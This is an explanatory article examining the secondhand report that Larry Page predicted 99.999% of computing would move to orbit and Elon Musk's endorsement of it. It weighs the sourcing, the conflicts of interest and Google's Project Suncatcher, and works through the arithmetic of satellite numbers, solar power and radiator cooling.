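# Larry Page's reported prediction that 99.999% of computing will move to space, and Elon Musk's endorsement of it

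## What Page is reported to have said, and what Musk endorsed

An orbital data center is one or more satellites that carry computer chips for general or AI work and run them on their own solar power. Almost all computing takes place on the ground today. In November 2026, news outlets reported that Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, had predicted that 99.999% of it will eventually move to space. Elon Musk, the chief executive of the rocket and satellite company SpaceX, called the prediction accurate.

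The prediction became public through an episode of the investing podcast *Invest Like the Best*, released on 4 November 2026. The episode, titled "Martin Casado on Frontier Model Economics, AI's Slowdown, and the Cursor Deal", is an interview with Casado, a general partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. According to EconoTimes' *Musk Backs Secondhand Page Claim as Google Tests Orbital AI* (2026), the host, Patrick O'Shaughnessy, told a story he had heard about Page. In the story, someone asked Page what portion of computing would operate in space, and he answered "five nines", engineers' shorthand for 99.999%. O'Shaughnessy had only just heard the story, according to Diniar's *Musk Dukung Prediksi Larry Page, 99,999 Persen Komputasi Dunia Bisa Beroperasi* (2026), an Indonesian article that draws on the US financial site Benzinga. On Sunday 8 November, Musk replied to a clip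 of the episode on X, his social network: "Larry Page has made many accurate predictions and this is one of them."

The story therefore passed through at least two people, the questioner and O'Shaughnessy, before it reached the public. There may have been more, since the press reports name neither the questioner nor the person who passed the story on. O'Shaughnessy's account is good evidence that the story was circulating among technology investors in the autumn of 2026, but much weaker evidence of what Page said. People are fairly likely to repeat a two-word answer accurately, but they may not repeat the question accurately, and here the answer's meaning depends almost entirely on the question. The answer would fit both "How much AI computing could end up in orbit one day?" and "How much of all computing will be in orbit?", but it would make a very different claim in each case.

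Musk was replying to the clip and did not write that he had heard the prediction from Page, so his post adds no evidence about what Page said. The two men have known each other for many years, so Musk may have had other grounds for believing the story, but he gave none. The post does show Musk's own opinion, which was already public. 凤凰网's *全球首富马斯克预言：2029年太空AI算力将远超地面算力* (2026), an article on a Chinese news portal, reported his 31 October forecast that computing capacity in orbit would far exceed capacity on the ground in 2029. Fraga (2026), in *Musk admite que Larry Page pode estar certo sobre explorar a galáxia*, reported on 30 October that Musk also thought Page might be right about self-replicating probes exploring the galaxy by 2100.

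Some coverage presented the story with more certainty as it spread. EconoTimes and IBTimes UK's *'This Is One of Them'* (2026) both described the account as secondhand. Diniar opened by stating flatly that Page predicts that nearly all the world's computing capacity could run in space, and explained only two paragraphs later that the figure came from a podcast host's anecdote. The opening also changed "would" to "could". A reader who saw only the opening would think Page had published the forecast himself.

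No first-hand statement by Page has been found. EconoTimes noted that his exact words, what he meant by "compute" and any timetable remain unverified, and the date of the conversation is unknown. Compute is the industry's word for the capacity to carry out calculations, and it is conveniently measured by the electrical power the computers draw. If Page meant only AI data centers, the prediction leaves out phones, laptops, cars and factory controllers. If he meant every processor, those devices and all data centers on the ground could together make up at most one part in 100,000 of the total.

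Page may also have meant 99.999% as a figure of speech. In the data center business, "five nines" usually describes reliability, and a service that works 99.999% of the time is down for about five minutes a year. Latitude Media (2026) used the phrase this way in summarizing an interview with Amin Vahdat, Google's chief technologist for AI infrastructure, who explained that Google is moving away from five nines for certain workloads in exchange for doubling its compute capacity. An engineer asked about a share may use the same phrase to mean "practically all of it". This seems the more natural reading of an offhand remark with no calculation behind it, and it would mean that the last two or three nines add no information. Musk, however, endorsed the answer without qualification, and the headlines gave it as a percentage.

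### Who stands to gain

Page and Musk would both profit if computing moved into orbit. Page ran Google's parent company, Alphabet, until 2019, and he and his co-founder Sergey Brin have long held special shares that carry a majority of its votes. Google has its own research project on orbital data centers, and Alphabet owns a large stake in SpaceX. Google invested in SpaceX in 2015, and its executive Donald Harrison joined the SpaceX board that year, according to El Imparcial's *Un alto directivo de Google renuncia al consejo de SpaceX* (2026). By November 2026 the holding had grown slightly, from 551.2 million shares to about 555 million, and London Stock Exchange Group data showed Alphabet as SpaceX's largest single institutional shareholder, as reported in 凤凰网's *谷歌高管哈里森辞去 SpaceX董事会职务* (2026).

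Musk's interest is more direct. SpaceX has applied to launch up to a million data center satellites, and *Elon Musk Tells SpaceX Employees 'AI Will be 99% The Value of SpaceX'* (Terzo, 2026) reports that he told employees in August 2026 that AI would account for 99% of the company's value within five years. Outside investors now have a financial stake in the idea too, because SpaceX sold shares to the public in a listing that The Information's *‘Mr. IPO’ on SpaceX’s Historic Listing, Anthropic’s Repelling Data Retention Policy* (2026) put at $2 trillion. *Evolution of Technology*, from the technology newsletter Stratechery, summarizes in one line the newsletter's view that no financial model justifies the share offering, but that data centers in space are plausible and that this might be enough. If that is right, part of SpaceX's share price depends on people believing something close to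 what Musk endorsed.

Google and SpaceX are rivals in this field but also depend on each other. Google booked its first test satellite on a SpaceX rocket. When Google's researchers estimated future launch prices, in a paper described at the end of this section, they used only SpaceX data because SpaceX is by far the leading launch provider. They also wrote that machine learning in space would create steady demand for Starship, SpaceX's largest rocket. SpaceX can therefore earn money from Google's orbital data centers, and Alphabet can earn money from any that SpaceX builds because it is a SpaceX shareholder.

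This closeness has caused some strain. Harrison told SpaceX on 4 November, coincidentally the day of the podcast episode, that he was leaving its board, according to a company filing reported in Nieuws.nl's *SpaceX-bestuurslid vertrekt na Amerikaanse midterms* (2026). SpaceX said he had no disagreement with it over operations, policies or practices. Musk wrote that Harrison's job at Alphabet had created too many conflicts of interest with his seat on the board. Neither statement mentions orbital computing. SpaceX was also considering a merger with Tesla, Musk's car company, at the time, which could raise other conflicts of interest.

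Casado may not be disinterested either. His episode's title mentions "the Cursor Deal", after the AI coding company Cursor, and his firm's website (a16z, 2025) lists a post he co-wrote, "Cursor + SpaceXAI: the fastest iterating team wins". The titles suggest that the firm has a business connection to SpaceX.

Musk's agreement with Page should not count as an independent opinion, because both men's wealth depends partly on the same company. That doesn't make the prediction wrong. People often invest in what they sincerely expect, and Musk may have based his company's plans on his forecast rather than shaped the forecast to suit the plans.

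### What an orbital data center does with its sunlight

The idea is related to an older one, space-based solar power, in which satellites collect sunlight, convert it into microwaves or laser light and beam it to a ground station that turns it back into electricity. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025), the Google paper mentioned above, traces that proposal to Isaac Asimov's 1941 short story "Reason" and notes that getting the power back to Earth has always been a major challenge. An orbital data center avoids this problem by using the electricity to run chips on board the satellite, so that only data travels to and from the ground. Philip Johnston, who heads Starcloud, a startup that builds such satellites, makes the same point in Sequoia Capital's *Greetings, Earthlings*, saying that his company set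 out to consume the power close to its source.

In *Elon's Space Data Centers Don't Add Up. Space Power Does*, Bronsdon (2026) interviewed Richard Campbell, who prefers the older scheme, space solar power, to AI data centers in orbit. Campbell calls communication the showstopper for orbital data centers and finds that the math for space solar power makes sense. He and the Google researchers thus disagree about whether energy or data is harder to move, and the answer depends largely on what the computers are doing.

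AI work consists mainly of training and inference. Training sets a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. It usually occupies many thousands of chips at once, and because these must keep exchanging partial results, a slow connection delays the whole group. Inference means running the finished model to answer requests. Each request needs far fewer chips and does not have to wait for the results of other requests. Google uses tensor processing units (TPUs), chips it designs for its own data centers. In its large ground-based clusters, each TPU has a connection that carries hundreds of gigabits per second, while commercially available laser links between satellites carry 1 to 100, according to Agüera y Arcas and colleagues. Inference is therefore easier to put in orbit, and Johnston expects it to go there first. Google's shift of focus from training to inference also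 helps, because it makes smaller and more scattered data centers practical, as Latitude Media reported. But for space to hold 99.999% of computing, training would have to move there too, or shrink to almost nothing as a fraction of all computing.

The main attraction of orbit is steady sunlight. Most satellites fly in low Earth orbit, the region up to about 2,000 km above the ground, where a typical satellite spends roughly a third of each circuit in the Earth's shadow. A satellite in a dawn-dusk orbit largely avoids the shadow by passing near the poles and following the line between day and night, so its panels can face the Sun almost all the time. This line moves as the Earth travels around the Sun, and the orbit has to move with it. The extra pull of the Earth's slight bulge at the equator gradually turns the plane of the orbit, and with the right altitude and tilt the plane turns exactly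 once a year. Engineers call such an orbit sun-synchronous. Signals from it take longer to reach some places on the ground, which Agüera y Arcas and colleagues accept in return for the power.

They state the gain as up to eight times as much solar energy per year as a panel at mid-latitude on Earth receives. Sunlight above the atmosphere delivers about 1,361 watts per square meter, so a panel that always faced the Sun would receive about 11,900 kilowatt-hours per square meter in a year. One eighth of that is about 1,490 kilowatt-hours, or an average of 170 watts, which is a reasonable value for a temperate climate. A desert site would receive considerably more, so the gain over it would be smaller. The ratio also concerns energy per square meter of panel, which would settle the matter if panels were the main expense. But panels in orbit also have to be launched, and eight panels on the ground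 could collect as much energy as one in orbit.

### Why companies are looking beyond the ground

Google, Starcloud and SpaceX all begin their case with electricity. In June 2026 Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government research center, estimated that data centers could use between 9.5% and 15.3% of the country's electricity in 2030, depending on the scenario, as EconoTimes reported. The main difficulty is getting new power to a particular site quickly, since even the upper figure would leave more than five sixths of the national supply for other users. Johnston says permits alone take five to ten years for a new 100-megawatt energy project, particularly in North America. He sells the space-based alternative, so his figure is presumably not the one most favorable to data centers on the ground. But Google also reports delays in connecting to the grid, and Vahdat described on-site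 power plants as a way to supply data centers while they wait.

Local opposition has grown at the same time. In June 2026 The Information ran a headline about more than 300 bans and moratoriums threatening US data center construction. By autumn the issue had reached national politics. Stratechery (2026) describes data centers as by far the most common topic of campaign advertisements seen while watching baseball in Wisconsin, with candidates of both parties accusing their opponents of supporting them. It also reports that Texas voters elected a governor, Gina Hinojosa, who had pledged a moratorium on building them. TWiT's *Unsustainably High* (2026), a technology podcast, devoted an episode to what its hosts called an unprecedented backlash in the elections.

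Casado based his argument on this opposition. On *Invest Like the Best*, he mentioned the hundreds of bills that would restrict new data centers in the United States, and argued that the hurdles to construction could lead operators to look abroad or to space. His argument is mainly about permission to build rather than engineering, since a data center in orbit would have no neighbors who could vote against it.

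This convincingly explains why companies have become interested, but it is rather weak support for the 99.999% figure because, as Casado himself mentions, operators can go abroad. An operator who cannot build in Texas can build in any country that welcomes data centers, so orbit has to beat the best of those countries. Laws also change, and the motive would fade if American voters came to accept data centers again or if utilities shortened the wait for a connection. For nearly all computing to move to orbit and stay there, orbit would need an advantage that holds even where land, power and permits are easy to get.

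### Google's Project Suncatcher

Project Suncatcher is the closest Page's old company has come to making a case for such an advantage. Google (2025) announced it on 4 November 2025, exactly a year before the podcast episode, as a long-range research project to "one day scale machine learning in space". Google's partner for the first tests in orbit is Planet, which builds and operates imaging satellites, and a first prototype launched in October 2026.

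The paper by Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, which Google released with the announcement, starts from the Sun's output of 3.86 × 10²⁶ watts, more than 100 trillion times humanity's total electricity production. The authors reason that if AI turns out to be a general-purpose technology like electricity or the steam engine, its energy demand will keep growing, and at some point the best way to meet it will be to tap the Sun more directly. Their conclusion depends on that "if", and they don't say when this would happen. Satellites near the Earth can also reach only a minute part of the Sun's output. The authors estimate that the dawn-dusk band of low Earth orbit has room for terawatts of computing. By their ratio, humanity's entire electricity production is a little under four terawatts, so the band's capacity is limited but could support a computing industry on the scale of today's whole electricity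 supply.

Google's design uses many modest-sized satellites instead of one giant station. Each satellite launches complete, with its own solar panels and TPUs. Pipes carry heat from the chips to radiators, which emit it as infrared light, and laser links join the satellites into one computer. Other groups have proposed single structures far too large for any existing or planned rocket to carry. People or robots would have to assemble these structures in space, and they would need extra mass to hold together and have more difficulty dodging debris.

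The satellites must fly close together to keep the laser links between them fast. A laser beam spreads as it travels, and beyond a certain range the light that reaches the receiver falls with the square of the distance. The paper gives the example of a cluster of 81 satellites within a radius of 1 km, at an average altitude of 650 km, where one orbit takes about 98 minutes. The distance between neighboring satellites varies between roughly 100 and 200 meters during each orbit. No constellation has yet flown in so tight a formation at this scale, and the paper proposes a control system based on machine learning to keep the satellites close without collisions. Radio is enough for contact with the ground in a pilot project, but a full system would need lasers that work through the atmosphere. The paper lists that as work still to be done, together with cooling, reliability and the repair of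 broken chips.

They describe their method as working backward from a future in which "the majority of AI computation happens in space". They assume this future to show what engineers would have to solve along the way, and they do not try to prove that it will arrive. It is also far more modest than the future in the podcast story. Orbit would have a majority with 51% of AI computing, only slightly more than the ground, whereas Page's reported figure of 99.999% would give orbit 99,999 times as much computing as the ground. Google's premise also covers only AI computation, while the question in O'Shaughnessy's story was about computing in general.

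## What a 99.999% share would require

Simple arithmetic turns the share into an amount of hardware. If the computers on Earth draw a power G and the computers in orbit draw a power S, orbit's share is S / (S + G), and so

S = G × share / (1 − share).

A 99.999% share would require 99,999 watts of computing in orbit for every watt left on the ground (0.99999 / 0.00001). The calculations in this section are original, except for figures credited to a source.

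The answer depends on how much power the computing left on the ground would use (G), which nobody knows. A convenient value for G is 20 gigawatts (GW), the average draw of US data centers in 2023 according to *Orbital Data Centers* (Turyshev, 2026). The International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* gives the newest worldwide figure, 485 terawatt-hours for 2025, an average of about 55 GW. Leaving 20 GW on Earth would therefore mean keeping a little over a third of today's data center load.

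With 20 GW of computing on the ground, orbit would need 2,000 terawatts (TW). The world used 28,600 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026), which is an average of about 3.3 TW. The computers in orbit would draw about 600 times that. Turyshev calculates that 1 GW takes 10,000 satellites of 100 kilowatts (kW) each, not counting spares or relay satellites. At that rate, 2,000 TW would take 20 billion satellites.

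| Share in orbit | Power in orbit, with 20 GW on the ground | Satellites of 100 kW |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 GW | 200,000 |
| 83% | 100 GW | 1 million |
| 99% | 2 TW | 20 million |
| 99.6% | 5 TW | 50 million |
| 99.9% | 20 TW | 200 million |
| 99.99% | 200 TW | 2 billion |
| 99.999% | 2,000 TW | 20 billion |

Each additional nine in orbit's share requires ten times as many satellites. One million satellites, the number in SpaceX's application, would give orbit a large majority against 20 GW on the ground, but reaching 99.999% would take 20,000 times as many. If all of the world's 2025 data centers kept running, one million satellites would give orbit only a 64% share.

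Satellites also wear out. Telecompetitor's *SpaceX acquires xAI as Musk eyes space based data centers* reports that Musk sees a path to launching 1 TW a year from Earth. If each satellite lasts five years, a fleet launched at that rate stops growing at 5 TW, which corresponds to the 99.6% share in the table, because new satellites then only replace old ones. Maintaining 2,000 TW would take 400 TW of new satellites every year. At the 100 kW per ton that Musk assumes, each year's satellites would weigh 4 billion tons, and launching them on rockets that carry 200 tons each would take about 38 launches a minute.

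### How much fits in the dawn-dusk orbit

Other estimates of the dawn-dusk band's capacity are much lower than the terawatts in Google's paper, mostly because of what they assume about spacing.

*The data center in space is a gamble on five numbers* (Nandlall, 2026) considers orbits at altitudes of 600 to 850 km, each about 44,000 km around. About 880 satellites fit on each orbit if they are 50 km apart. Nandlall estimates a total of 8,000 to 10,000 satellites, or about 1 GW if each supplies 120 kW to its computers. Spacing them 10 km apart raises this to roughly 10 GW, which he treats as the limit of what is safe.

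*Towards Genuine Coexistence* (2026), a study of how satellites interfere with radio telescopes, gets a far higher number from the same 50 km spacing. It treats each altitude as a spherical surface, of which dawn-dusk orbits can use about a sixth, and allots every satellite a patch 50 km on a side. About 41,000 satellites then fit at one altitude and 210,000 in five layers between 600 and 800 km. At 120 kW each, those 210,000 would supply 25 GW. One million satellites would fill about two thirds of the band from 500 to 2,000 km, so the whole band would hold about 1.5 million, supplying 180 GW.

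The two estimates differ mainly in how many orbital paths run side by side. Nandlall's total implies about ten, while the patches add up to nearly 50 full paths in each of the five layers. Neither number is a physical limit. Nandlall calls his an order-of-magnitude estimate and notes that the US regulator has declined to set a general separation distance for large constellations.

Google's terawatts become plausible if each patch holds a whole cluster instead of one satellite. With 81 satellites per cluster, as in the example of Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, and 100 kW per satellite, the patches between 600 and 800 km would hold 1.7 TW, and those between 500 and 2,000 km would hold about 12 TW. To reach 12 TW, operators would have to steer more than a million tight formations past one another. With 20 GW of computing on the ground, the share in space would still be only 99.8%.

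Companies could also use other low orbits, and SpaceX plans to. *The Impact of Orbital Data Centers* (2026) models SpaceX's constellation as 998,240 satellites at altitudes of 686 to 1,002 km, some in orbits tilted only about 30° to the equator. According to *Eclipse-minimising sun-synchronous orbits in a mean-Sun rotating frame* (2026), satellites in such orbits are in sunlight 64% to 77% of the time. A satellite in a dawn-dusk orbit is in sunlight 94.6% of the time at 500 km and has no eclipses from about 1,400 km up.

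Nandlall argues that a million-satellite fleet that leaves the dawn-dusk band loses the solar advantage that was the reason for going to space, but that seems too strong. A panel that faces the Sun 64% of the time still averages about 870 watts per square meter, roughly five times as much as the mid-latitude panel in Google's comparison. The operator would need larger panels and batteries to make up for the missing third. Leaving the band also opens up more room, but not enough for a 99.999% share. Using every direction of orbit up to 2,000 km would multiply the number of patches by six. With a full cluster in each, the total would be about 73 TW, and a 99.999% share would require 27 times that.

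In principle, low orbit receives enough sunlight to supply 2,000 TW, though the structures would have to be enormous. The Earth's disc intercepts about 174,000 TW, or 1.361 kW per square meter over a circle with the Earth's radius. Panels that turn 22% of sunlight into electricity, the efficiency Google's researchers assume for Starlink satellites, would have to catch about 9,100 TW to deliver 2,000 TW. They would cover 6.7 million square kilometers, somewhat less than the area of Australia. The dawn-dusk ring between 500 and 2,000 km has about ten times that area facing the Sun. Nandlall describes a Starcloud proposal for a 5 GW station with a solar array about 4 km on a side, and 400,000 such stations would produce 2,000 TW.

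Heat is a better reason to go farther out. Almost all the sunlight that the panels absorb eventually leaves the satellites as infrared light, and the Earth fills much of the view from a low orbit. For upright panels in the dawn-dusk ring, between an eighth and a fifth of the heat would reach the Earth. That is at least 1,000 TW that would otherwise have missed the planet, or 2 to 3 watts per square meter of its surface. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere adds a little under 4 watts per square meter. This is a rough estimate, and better radiators could reduce the heating, but nobody would choose to put that much power so close to the Earth if the rest of the solar system were available.

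Musk wrote that factories on the Moon and an electromagnetic launcher could send 500 to 1,000 TW of AI satellites into deep space each year, according to Universe Today. If each satellite lasted five years, the fleet would level off at 2,500 to 5,000 TW, enough for a 99.999% share with 20 GW of computing left on Earth. So the prediction he endorsed fits his plans for the Moon and deep space much better than the million satellites SpaceX has applied to launch.

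### How the answer changes with the total, the measure and the date

All of this assumes that computing grows enormously. If the total instead stayed at 20 GW and 99.999% of it moved to orbit, 200 kW would remain on Earth. Nandlall equates 120 kW with roughly one high-end AI rack, a cabinet of servers about the size of a large refrigerator, so 200 kW would be enough for fewer than two racks. The satellites' control centers alone might need more than that. A 99.999% share therefore makes sense only if computing in orbit grows far beyond today's total.

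The power needed also depends on how compute is measured. If chips in orbit performed ten times as many operations per watt as those on the ground, a 99.999% share of operations would need 200 TW in orbit instead of 2,000. The difference might be that large if new AI chips in orbit were compared with old office servers on the ground. Chips on the ground could also be the more efficient ones, because operators there can replace them, while a satellite keeps the ones it launched with. Nandlall gives AI chips an economic life of three to four years and the satellites five to seven.

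Power is an imperfect measure too. The 20 GW is an average that includes cooling, whereas 100 kW is what a satellite can deliver to its computers. Ground data centers also don't use all their capacity all the time. If they ran at half capacity on average, an example Turyshev uses, 20 GW would correspond to 40 GW of equipment, and the million satellites' share would fall from 83% to 71%.

Whether the prediction covers only data centers or all devices matters even more. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) counts servers, storage, network equipment and the buildings' own systems. It leaves out cryptocurrency mining and doesn't cover phones, laptops or cars. Suppose five billion phones each use 15 watt-hours a day, about one battery charge. Together they would draw about 3 GW, and orbital computing would need about 300 TW to reach a 99.999% share,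 even if every data center on Earth closed. Screens and radios use much of the phones' energy, but if only a tenth went into computing, orbital computing would still need about 30 TW. People will presumably keep carrying some kind of computer, so a prediction about all computing is hard to fulfill however well orbital data centers do.

The amounts of computing in space and on the ground both depend on the date. The IEA expects data centers to use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, an average of 108 GW. With that load on the ground, a million satellites would have 48% of computing, and a 99.999% share would take about 10,800 TW in space. The IEA's projection implies that consumption doubles roughly every five years. If all computing grew at that pace from 55 GW in 2025, it would reach 2,000 TW shortly after 2100. AI could well grow faster, and the IEA expects the consumption of AI-focused data centers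 to triple by 2030, but a 99.999% share is still about 15 doublings away.

Some forecasts cover new capacity rather than all computing in use. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) predicts that orbit will have no meaningful share of compute before 2030, but considers it credible that space could house much or even most of the capacity built in the 2030s. Housing most new capacity is much easier than housing most of the installed total, because existing data centers on Earth will keep running. Their share would fall to one part in 100,000 only if their owners also stopped replacing old machines.

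### Three readings of the prediction

Page's reported answer could be a literal forecast, a claim about where energy is in the very long run, or a figure of speech for "nearly all". His exact words are unknown, so the evidence about the conversation doesn't show which he meant.

Taken literally, the forecast is true if, on some date, computers in space draw at least 99,999 times as much power as computers on Earth. Even if those in space drew 5 TW, more than all the electricity the world uses now, those on Earth could draw only 50 megawatts, a small part of what one modern data center campus uses. Without a date, no observation could refute the forecast, because its defenders could always say it would come true later.

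The claim about energy is easier to defend. Musk has said that "Space-based AI is obviously the only way to scale", which Condon and O'Brien (2026) take as their title. The Earth intercepts only about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output. If computing kept growing and went wherever there was sunlight to run it, 99.999% would eventually be too low. That requires demand to grow many thousandfold, and most computing would have to be work that can be done far from its users. The claim fails if demand stops growing while the Earth can still power it, or if better chips and software absorb the growth. So far they have not. The IEA says that the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year, yet data centers used 17% more electricity in 2025 than the year before. A few years of such growth are little evidence that it can continue for a century.

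If 99.999% is a figure of speech, the prediction requires only that space host what people would call nearly all computing. Open Magazine's *AI Data Centres in Space?* (2026) describes Musk as predicting in September that space would eventually host almost all compute, without the 99.999% figure. With 20 GW on the ground, a 95% share would take 380 GW in orbit and a 99% share about 2 TW. Both exceed what the dawn-dusk band could hold with one 120 kW satellite every 50 km, but Google's clusters could provide either amount if they can fly safely in such numbers. The prediction would be false in this sense if the ground kept, say, a fifth of all computing. That could easily happen if orbit suited only some kinds of work, or if it never became much cheaper than a good site on Earth.

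## Calculations of power, heat and satellite mass

A satellite that supplies 100 kW to its computers has to collect that power from sunlight and then get rid of it as heat, because chips turn practically all their electricity into heat. Both require large surfaces. Published estimates agree fairly well on how large the panels and radiators must be but disagree widely on the satellite's mass.

### From sunlight to the chips

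Each square meter of a solar panel in space receives 1,361 watts of sunlight. Its output is that figure multiplied by the efficiency of the cells and by the share of the panel's area they cover. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues assume 22% efficiency and 90% coverage for SpaceX's Starlink internet satellites, which gives about 270 watts per square meter. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (van Berkel, 2026) gets about 400 with cells that are 30% efficient. Quartz (2026) reports that SpaceX's own figure is 250 for AI1, the first satellite design for Starmind, the company's planned data center constellation. At these outputs, a 100 kW panel would cover between 250 and 400 square meters.

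The panels must produce considerably more than the computers use. Turyshev, who works at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, gives a formula for the area that amounts to

panel area = (computing power × overhead × eclipse factor) / (output per square meter × wiring efficiency × aging factor).

For each kilowatt of computing, he assumes that pumps, pointing, communications and voltage conversion take another 25%, so the satellite needs 1.25 kW. The electronics between the panels and the rest of the satellite lose 8%, which raises the requirement to 1.36 kW. He assumes sunlight 95% of the time in a dawn-dusk orbit and a battery that returns 90% of the energy it stores, which raises it to 1.44 kW. Radiation and other wear reduce the panels' output by 15% over their life, so new panels have to produce 1.69 kW. At 300 watts per square meter, that takes 5.64 square meters. One megawatt of computing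 needs 5,640 square meters, a square about 75 m on a side.

SpaceX's design is close to this. AI1's panels produce 150 kW, which takes 600 square meters at 250 watts per square meter. Its computers use 120 kW on average, so it needs 5 square meters of panel per kilowatt of computing. These figures are from June 2026, and the design has since grown. In October, Jin (2026) reported panels of more than 250 kW and a span of over 75 m in *Каждый спутник Star Mind от Маска получит панели мощностью свыше 250 кВт*. SatNews' *SpaceX Unveils 250 kW Starlink Gen3 AI Satellites Featuring 10 Tbps Throughput* (2026) also gave 250 kW. The June figures are still useful for comparison because they cover power, radiator area and mass for the same design.

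Outside the dawn-dusk band, eclipses add a lot of weight. At an altitude of 550 km in a moderately tilted orbit, a satellite can spend 36 minutes of every 95-minute circuit in shadow. By Turyshev's formulas, its panels would have to be 57% larger to charge the battery as well as run the computers. The battery would go through about 27,000 cycles in five years, and the more deeply it discharges each time, the sooner it wears out. With cells that store 200 watt-hours per kilogram, it would weigh between 6 and 15 kg per kilowatt of computing, depending on how deeply the operator discharges it. Together with the extra panels, this adds 15 to 25 kg per kilowatt. SpaceX's plan to use some of these orbits is therefore possible but would require heavier satellites.

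### From the chips to the radiator

Heat leaves a chip through a metal plate pressed against it. A coolant carries the heat to the radiator, either through a pumped loop or through heat pipes, which are sealed tubes in which a liquid evaporates at the hot end and condenses at the cold end. The radiator emits the heat as infrared light.

On the ground, air or water carries heat away from a server. In orbit there is neither, and sunlight adds heat. *Data centers in space make no sense to me* (2026), a post on the physics blog nanoscale views, lists the coldness of space among the usual arguments for orbital data centers, but responds that a vacuum is an excellent insulator, which is why vacuum flasks keep coffee hot. A black plate facing the Sun near the Earth would settle at about 58°C even with nothing running on it, so a radiator has to stay edge-on to the Sun.

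SpaceX's *STARMIND*, the company's page about the constellation, says that heat "radiates freely into the vacuum of space" and that doing without chillers, cooling towers and fans cuts the power needed for cooling by an order of magnitude. That may well be true of electricity, but the operator spends on radiators what it saves on chillers. By the figures Google's researchers use, US data centers suited to AI consume 9% to 40% more electricity than their computers do, so the most efficient have little left to save. Turyshev's satellite needs 25% for everything besides computing.

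The size of the radiators follows from the Stefan-Boltzmann law, P = AσT⁴. P is the heat a surface emits in watts, A is its area in square meters, T is its temperature in kelvins (degrees Celsius plus 273), and σ is a constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. This simple form applies to a perfect emitter that has a uniform temperature and absorbs no heat from its surroundings.

At 370 K (97°C) each square meter emits about 1,060 watts, so a satellite that has to shed 100 kW needs 94 square meters of emitting surface, or a 47-square-meter panel that radiates from both sides. At 300 K (27°C) each square meter emits only 459 watts, and the satellite needs 218 square meters of surface. Either way the radiator is smaller than the solar panels. Longest Path Search's *Cooling in space* (2026), which starts from the same law, concludes that cooling is "definitely doable". *The hype is real for space-based data centres.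 So are the challenges* (2026), a World Economic Forum article by Pan, the founder of a company called Borrowing Arrows, is more pessimistic and argues that cooling may be the biggest obstacle the industry faces. The areas above support the more optimistic view, at least on whether cooling is possible.

Van Berkel also uses 370 K, citing a post in which Musk wrote that GPUs, the chips that do most AI work, are designed to operate at that temperature. But this is the chip's temperature, and the radiator has to be cooler because heat flows only from hot to cold and the temperature drops a few degrees at every joint along the way. Gaalema, Indyk and Staley (2026) estimate in *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* that Nvidia's Rubin chip runs at 85 to 90°C when its coolant is at 45°C. The coolant can be at most about 60°C if the chip is to stay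 below its limit of 105°C without being slowed down. A radiator at 60°C needs 143 square meters of emitting surface for 100 kW, about 50% more than at 370 K.

Van Berkel's check against a real satellite is weak support for his conclusion that passive cooling of 100 kW looks plausible. He estimates that a Starlink v2 mini generates 40 kW. Shedding that much heat at 370 K would take a two-sided radiator of 19 square meters, but photographs suggest that the satellite's radiators are only a third to half that size. Radiators that small could not emit 40 kW at 370 K, so the satellite most likely generates or sheds less than that, as van Berkel partly suggests.

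### What hotter chips cost

The obvious way to save weight is to let the chips run hot, because a hotter radiator can be smaller. Emission rises with the fourth power of temperature, so raising the radiator's temperature by 10%, from 350 to 385 K, cuts the area it needs by almost a third.

Hot chips waste energy, however. More current leaks through their transistors, and they need a higher voltage to work reliably. Gaalema and colleagues estimate that each token, the short piece of text a language model produces at each step, takes 0.213 joules with coolant at 45°C and 0.274 joules, or 29% more, at 60°C. The clock also slows from 2.38 to 2.05 GHz, so the same work takes more chips. The hotter radiator is 17% smaller for each watt, but the satellite has to shed 29% more heat for each token. By the simple law, its radiator would be about 7% larger for the same work, and its solar panels 29%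 larger. The team extrapolated these values from one published operating point, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but they suggest that running chips very hot is a poor choice.

Heat also shortens a chip's life, and a satellite operator has to launch spares or accept the loss. *AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026) calls heat the hidden and often binding limit on orbital computing. It notes that different kinds of work heat different parts of a chip, and that a satellite's temperature depends on where it has just been in its orbit. The software that assigns work would have to account for both, not just the average temperature.

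### Turyshev's radiator

For 1 MW of computing, the Stefan–Boltzmann law gives 941 square meters of emitting surface at 370 K. Turyshev gets 2,500 square meters, and adding his assumptions to the calculation one at a time accounts for the whole difference.

| Assumption | Emitting surface for 1 MW |
|---|---|
| Perfect radiator at 370 K | 941 m² |
| The satellite uses 25% more power than its computers | 1,176 m² |
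| The radiator runs at 350 K (77°C) | 1,469 m² |
| It emits 90% as well as a perfect surface, and other objects block 15% of its view | 1,920 m² |
| It absorbs 150 watts per square meter from the Sun, the Earth and the satellite itself | 2,500 m² |

The 150 watts is the easiest of these to dispute. Gaalema and colleagues allow only 12 to 34 watts of infrared from the Earth for a surface that always faces away from the Sun. With 34 watts, Turyshev's radiator would shrink to about 2,000 square meters. His radiator temperature of 77°C, on the other hand, is generous, because Gaalema and colleagues consider 60°C the limit for ordinary liquid cooling.

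AI1 has a much smaller radiator than the 300 square meters that Turyshev's ratio would give a satellite with 120 kW of computing. TechSpot's *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX's 230-foot-wide orbital AI data center satellite* (2026) gives up to 110 square meters of liquid radiators, or 220 square meters of emitting surface if both sides radiate. To shed 120 kW, these would have to run at about 40°C if they were perfect radiators, and at about 83°C with Turyshev's values for emission, view and absorbed heat. Ordinary server cooling would work at 40°C but not at 83°C. The design is therefore plausible, but it depends on keeping sunlight and the Earth's heat off the radiators.

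Large radiators are also more likely to be hit by micrometeoroids and debris, and a single hole can drain a coolant loop. The chance of avoiding a puncture falls exponentially with area. If a 100-square-meter radiator had a 90% chance of surviving its mission without a puncture, one of 2,500 square meters would have a 7% chance. Engineers therefore divide large radiators into sections with separate valves and loops, and AI1 has redundant pump loops and shielding. These measures add weight, which is why Turyshev allows 5 kg for each square meter.

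### How much a kilowatt weighs

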